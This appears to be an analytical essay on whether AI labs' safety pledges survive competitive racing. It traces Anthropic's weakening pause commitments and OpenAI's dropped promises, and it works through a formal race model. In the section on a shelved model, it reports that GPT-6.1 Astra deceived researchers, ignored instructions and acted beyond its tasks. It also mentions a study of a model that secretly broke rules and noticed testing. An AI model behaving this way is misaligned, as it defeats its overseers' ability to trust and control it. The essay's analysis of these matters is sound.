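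Anthropic has also reported its own violations. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. On Stahl's account, people who answer for breaking a rule accept that others may hold them to it. However, these lapses were easy to admit and the company judged them harmless, so admitting them is weaker evidence of a norm's force than following the norm when that requires a sacrifice.

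The practice also has to depend on the norm. AI development in general doesn't depend on a concern for safety, since a company could build advanced AI simply for profit. But a company that builds it for the sake of safety would lose that reason if it stopped caring about catastrophe, even though it might still sell the same models. The charge is therefore an objection to a strategy that a few companies follow. It doesn't apply to a researcher who looks for signs of deception in models that other people have built, because she adds no competitor to the race.

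### What happened to the promises to stop?

A developer shows how much it cares about safety when safety requires it to stop. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development of AI was about to cause a global catastrophe.

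The promise was meant to make competition encourage safety work. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that a company has a direct incentive to solve certain safety problems if it may not build a stronger model until it has solved them.

By May 2025, Anthropic had qualified the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company to pausing training if it lacked the required security. But in a new footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival endangered the world by going ahead without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

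Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released in February, went much further. In it, the company separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could take over the work of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

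| Version | When Anthropic commits itself to stop | How rivals' conduct affects this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | When it lacks the security its policy requires | It may lower the requirements if a rival goes ahead without them |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | When it cannot show that the risk is contained and is clearly ahead, or when its safeguards are weaker than those of competitors who can all show this | It makes no commitment to stop in a close race with careless rivals |

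So Anthropic has weakened its commitment to stop, and the commitment no longer covers a close race with careless rivals, where it would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the company to decide at the time.

Anthropic's stated reason is close to the critic's charge. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

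Anthropic gives other reasons as well. It often cannot tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the US government has shown little interest in regulation, and some of the security it would need may be impossible without a government's help. But a company facing these difficulties could wait if it had no competitors to fall behind.

Anthropic's defenders say that it never bound itself unconditionally. In a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, and that the company is responsible for this. In the comments, a reader replies that Anthropic could have stated such a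 condition at the start, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a "massive" change. The reader is right about the change, because amending a promise in this way weakens it even if the company reserved the right to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

OpenAI has given up similar promises. *Planning for AGI and beyond* named two checks on the company's incentives, a promise to step aside and assist a careful rival and a cap on investors' returns, meant to keep it from chasing unlimited profit. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise to step aside. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed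 the word "safely" from its mission statement. These changes are weaker evidence that competition was the cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that the prospect of controlling AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the answer is to share the technology widely.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

These are changes in the companies' promises, and their conduct may not have changed to match. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026) reports that it ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and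 accessed apps*).

OpenAI stopped even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement, was in the middle of an intense race, and had published no promise that obliged it to stop in this case. That decision is the best evidence that the norm still has force at OpenAI.

The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026). Customers also don't want an assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. A model that pleased its customers but was dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test.

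Outsiders have difficulty measuring how careful the companies are, partly because progress in safety can be hard to distinguish from progress in general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. On many tests, the more capable models also did better. For a popular test of truthfulness, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the test ranked the models exactly by capability. On others, including some tests of social bias, more capable models did not reliably do better. The researchers warned that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, and proposed that safety research concentrate on what does not improve by itself as models become more capable.

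This supports part of the charge, because a company could race ahead while sincerely believing, based on its test results, that it was making AI safer. But the finding describes the models and tests of 2024. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be more capable than its predecessor and still failed OpenAI's newer tests, so those tests don't just measure capability. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to stop secretly breaking rules, which reduced this behaviour from about 13 per cent of test cases to less than 1 per cent. This improved the model's safety, not just its capability. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

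### A model of the race

To show that the pressure comes from the race itself, the critic needs a mechanism that works even if everyone is sincere. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one in a simple mathematical model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
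- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

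Suppose that *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ *µ*, or 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected benefit by 0.005. It therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety level, and the risk of disaster is zero.

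Now a third team enters. A cut of 0.01 still raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but each team would now have won only one time in three, so the cut costs it only about 0.0033. All three therefore take fewer precautions. As they do so, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. They stop at a safety level of two thirds, where another cut would cost as much as it gained. The risk of disaster is now one in three, although no team wants a disaster. In general,

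risk of disaster = 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

when *µ* is smaller than *e* × *n*, and zero otherwise.

The danger disappears if capability matters enough compared with taking risks. With three teams and full enmity, a *µ* of 3 is enough. The danger also disappears if the teams mind losing less. With three teams and a *µ* of 2, all the teams take full precautions once enmity falls to two thirds.

Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. For the same *µ* and *e*, the risks are:

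| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Extra teams don't always increase the risk. If *µ* is 6, *e* is one half and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. In this situation, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

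It is less clear that the mechanism works when everyone is sincere. A team that cared only about avoiding disaster would have an enmity of zero, and if all the teams were like that, they would take full precautions however many of them there were. The critic has to explain why sincere people would mind losing. They may expect a rival to misuse an AI that works properly. They may also think their rivals are less careful, so that the world will be safer if they win, even if they have to relax some precautions to do it. Anthropic's argument about developers with weak protections is of this second kind. Sincere people can therefore weaken their precautions because they doubt that others are sincere or competent. That makes the mechanism plausible for the actual companies, but it depends on those doubts, which could change.

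### Would somebody else have built it anyway?

The companies' main reply is that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it. Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Armstrong and colleagues cannot settle whether a careful newcomer helps, because all the teams in their model have the same aims. But we can adapt their example by supposing that the third team always takes full precautions, whatever the others do, and that again no team knows any team's capabilities. The two older teams then lower their safety level to about 0.77, and the risk of disaster is about 18 per cent. That is lower than the 33 per cent risk with an ordinary third team, but higher than the zero risk with no third team. The older teams take fewer precautions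 because each has become less likely to win and so has less to lose.

The result is different in a race that is already crowded. With four ordinary teams, the risk is 50 per cent, and adding a fifth that takes full precautions leaves it almost unchanged, because the other four were already reckless and the careful team wins only about one time in 25. These figures show that a careful company can make a race more dangerous without doing anything dangerous itself, and that whether it does depends on what the race was like before it entered. They aren't estimates of any real danger, since nobody knows *µ* and *e*.

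When OpenAI began, Google already owned DeepMind, but few others were trying to build AGI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and rush out a competing product. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it feared a race, yet it did a great deal to start one. Anthropic had finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. By the time Anthropic released Claude in 2023, the race had started without it. Anthropic's claim that others would build the technology anyway was therefore much more plausible than OpenAI's had been in 2015.

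The model leaves out that a careful company may also make others more careful. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success for the race to the top. It would be a larger success if companies kept to their frameworks when doing so became expensive, but Anthropic has since weakened its own.

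Every developer can argue that others will build advanced AI anyway, and each one that acts on this argument strengthens it for the next. OpenAI's founders pointed to Google, and Anthropic's founders could point to OpenAI. Both may have been right about their competitors at the time. This pattern doesn't refute the argument, but a company that relies on it should count its own effect on competitors among the downsides of building AI.

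### Could binding rules remove the pressure?

A critic who alleges a built-in contradiction must also show that no repair would leave both the norm and the practice intact. One obvious repair is a law requiring the same precautions of every developer. The limit on working hours in British textile mills worked this way, because mill owners who shortened the day no longer had to fear rivals who didn't. If a similar law would work here, the companies have a collective action problem, as the six charities did, and Anthropic itself describes it as one.

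Whether such a law would leave the practice intact depends on how its participants describe their work. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to oversee all frontier AI developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, so it would not regard binding rules as the end of its work. Strict rules might pause development, since Anthropic said in 2023 that positive evidence of a model's safety was generally not yet possible. But it planned for pauses in the same document, so a pause would not end the practice either. On the company's own description, the repair is therefore possible in principle, and the charge of a built-in contradiction fails.

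The critic can answer that the practice itself prevents the repair or keeps undoing it. Companies that need billions of dollars to stay at the frontier have investors who dislike delay, and these companies can spend some of the money on politics. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it. The following year, OpenAI's president helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state laws on AI. If careful companies become rich enough to block the rules that would let them be careful, coordination is not the only problem.

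Other evidence suggests that frontier companies can help bring about regulation as well as resist it. Anthropic gave qualified support to the amended version of SB 1047 and endorsed a later California law, SB 53. It says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, all of which require developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks. A developer can publish such a plan and still race, so these laws relieve only a little of the competitive pressure.

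A national law would still leave foreign developers free to go ahead, so the repair eventually needs an agreement between governments that each can verify. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, and every developer might have to decide what to do about dangerous models before it exists. But the critic has to show that something in the practice rules the repair out, not just that it would be difficult.

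### A firm has aims, but a race has none

Rachel Fraser argued that only agents have to be coherent, so it matters whether the critic is accusing a company or the AI race. A company has aims and can change course. If Anthropic's entry made a catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise have been, Anthropic is like the hospital that caused more errors by dismissing nurses who made them. If its entry made a catastrophe less likely, the company is coherent, even if the race is now more dangerous than when it joined. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out, so the charge of incoherence is unproven for now.

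Anthropic's phrase "a calculated bet" is a fair answer to that charge, since a person who makes a bet and loses has not contradicted herself. But she should be able to say what would count as losing. Anthropic did something like this in 2026 when it listed which of its hopes for the policy had come true and which had not. It could also say what evidence would persuade it that its presence at the frontier was doing more harm than good. People who would die in a catastrophe might add that nobody asked them whether they wanted to be part of the bet. This objection is strong, but it is external criticism because it rests on a principle of consent that applies to any dangerous gamble.

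The race as a whole, like the forty fishing boats, has no purpose of its own, so it has none to defeat. A critic can still say that the race endangers nearly everyone, including the companies' employees, and that most of them would prefer to slow down if the others did too. This gives them a reason to change the race whether or not any single company is incoherent.

The way the strategy fails also suggests what to do. If careful companies cut corners because they have rivals, they need fewer rivals, less distrust or common rules. Hiring more sincere staff or writing better promises that each company keeps alone will not solve the problem. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. In the worked example, going from three teams to two would lower the risk from one in three to zero. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a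 careful rival and assist it would also have reduced the number of competitors, but OpenAI never had to keep the promise and left itself to judge whether a rival shared its values. A company could also stop building frontier models and study other companies' models, if they let it.

### What revising a pledge can change

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it removed a conflict between what it had promised and what it now expected to do in a race against careless rivals. Internal critics ask for this kind of consistency, which people can always achieve by lowering the ideal. But the same companies were still competing, with the same reasons to hurry, and a model that would have been too dangerous to train under the first policy was no safer under the third. If acting on the norm does bring about what the norm forbids, revising the pledge made Anthropic consistent without resolving that contradiction.

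The revision could still be the right decision. A promise to pause alone may be a bad promise if keeping it would only leave the frontier to reckless developers. Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", and that it could have kept its old promise in form by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Admitting that it would not keep the promise was more honest. But Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to choose between the promise and its place in the race, so nobody will find out which it would have chosen.

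Adorno worried that critics would have no standard to hold a society to once it stopped claiming to be good. OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it removed "safely" from its mission statement. Anthropic still says in detail what every developer should do, but it doesn't promise to do it if other developers don't. It has also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, which will address any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry.
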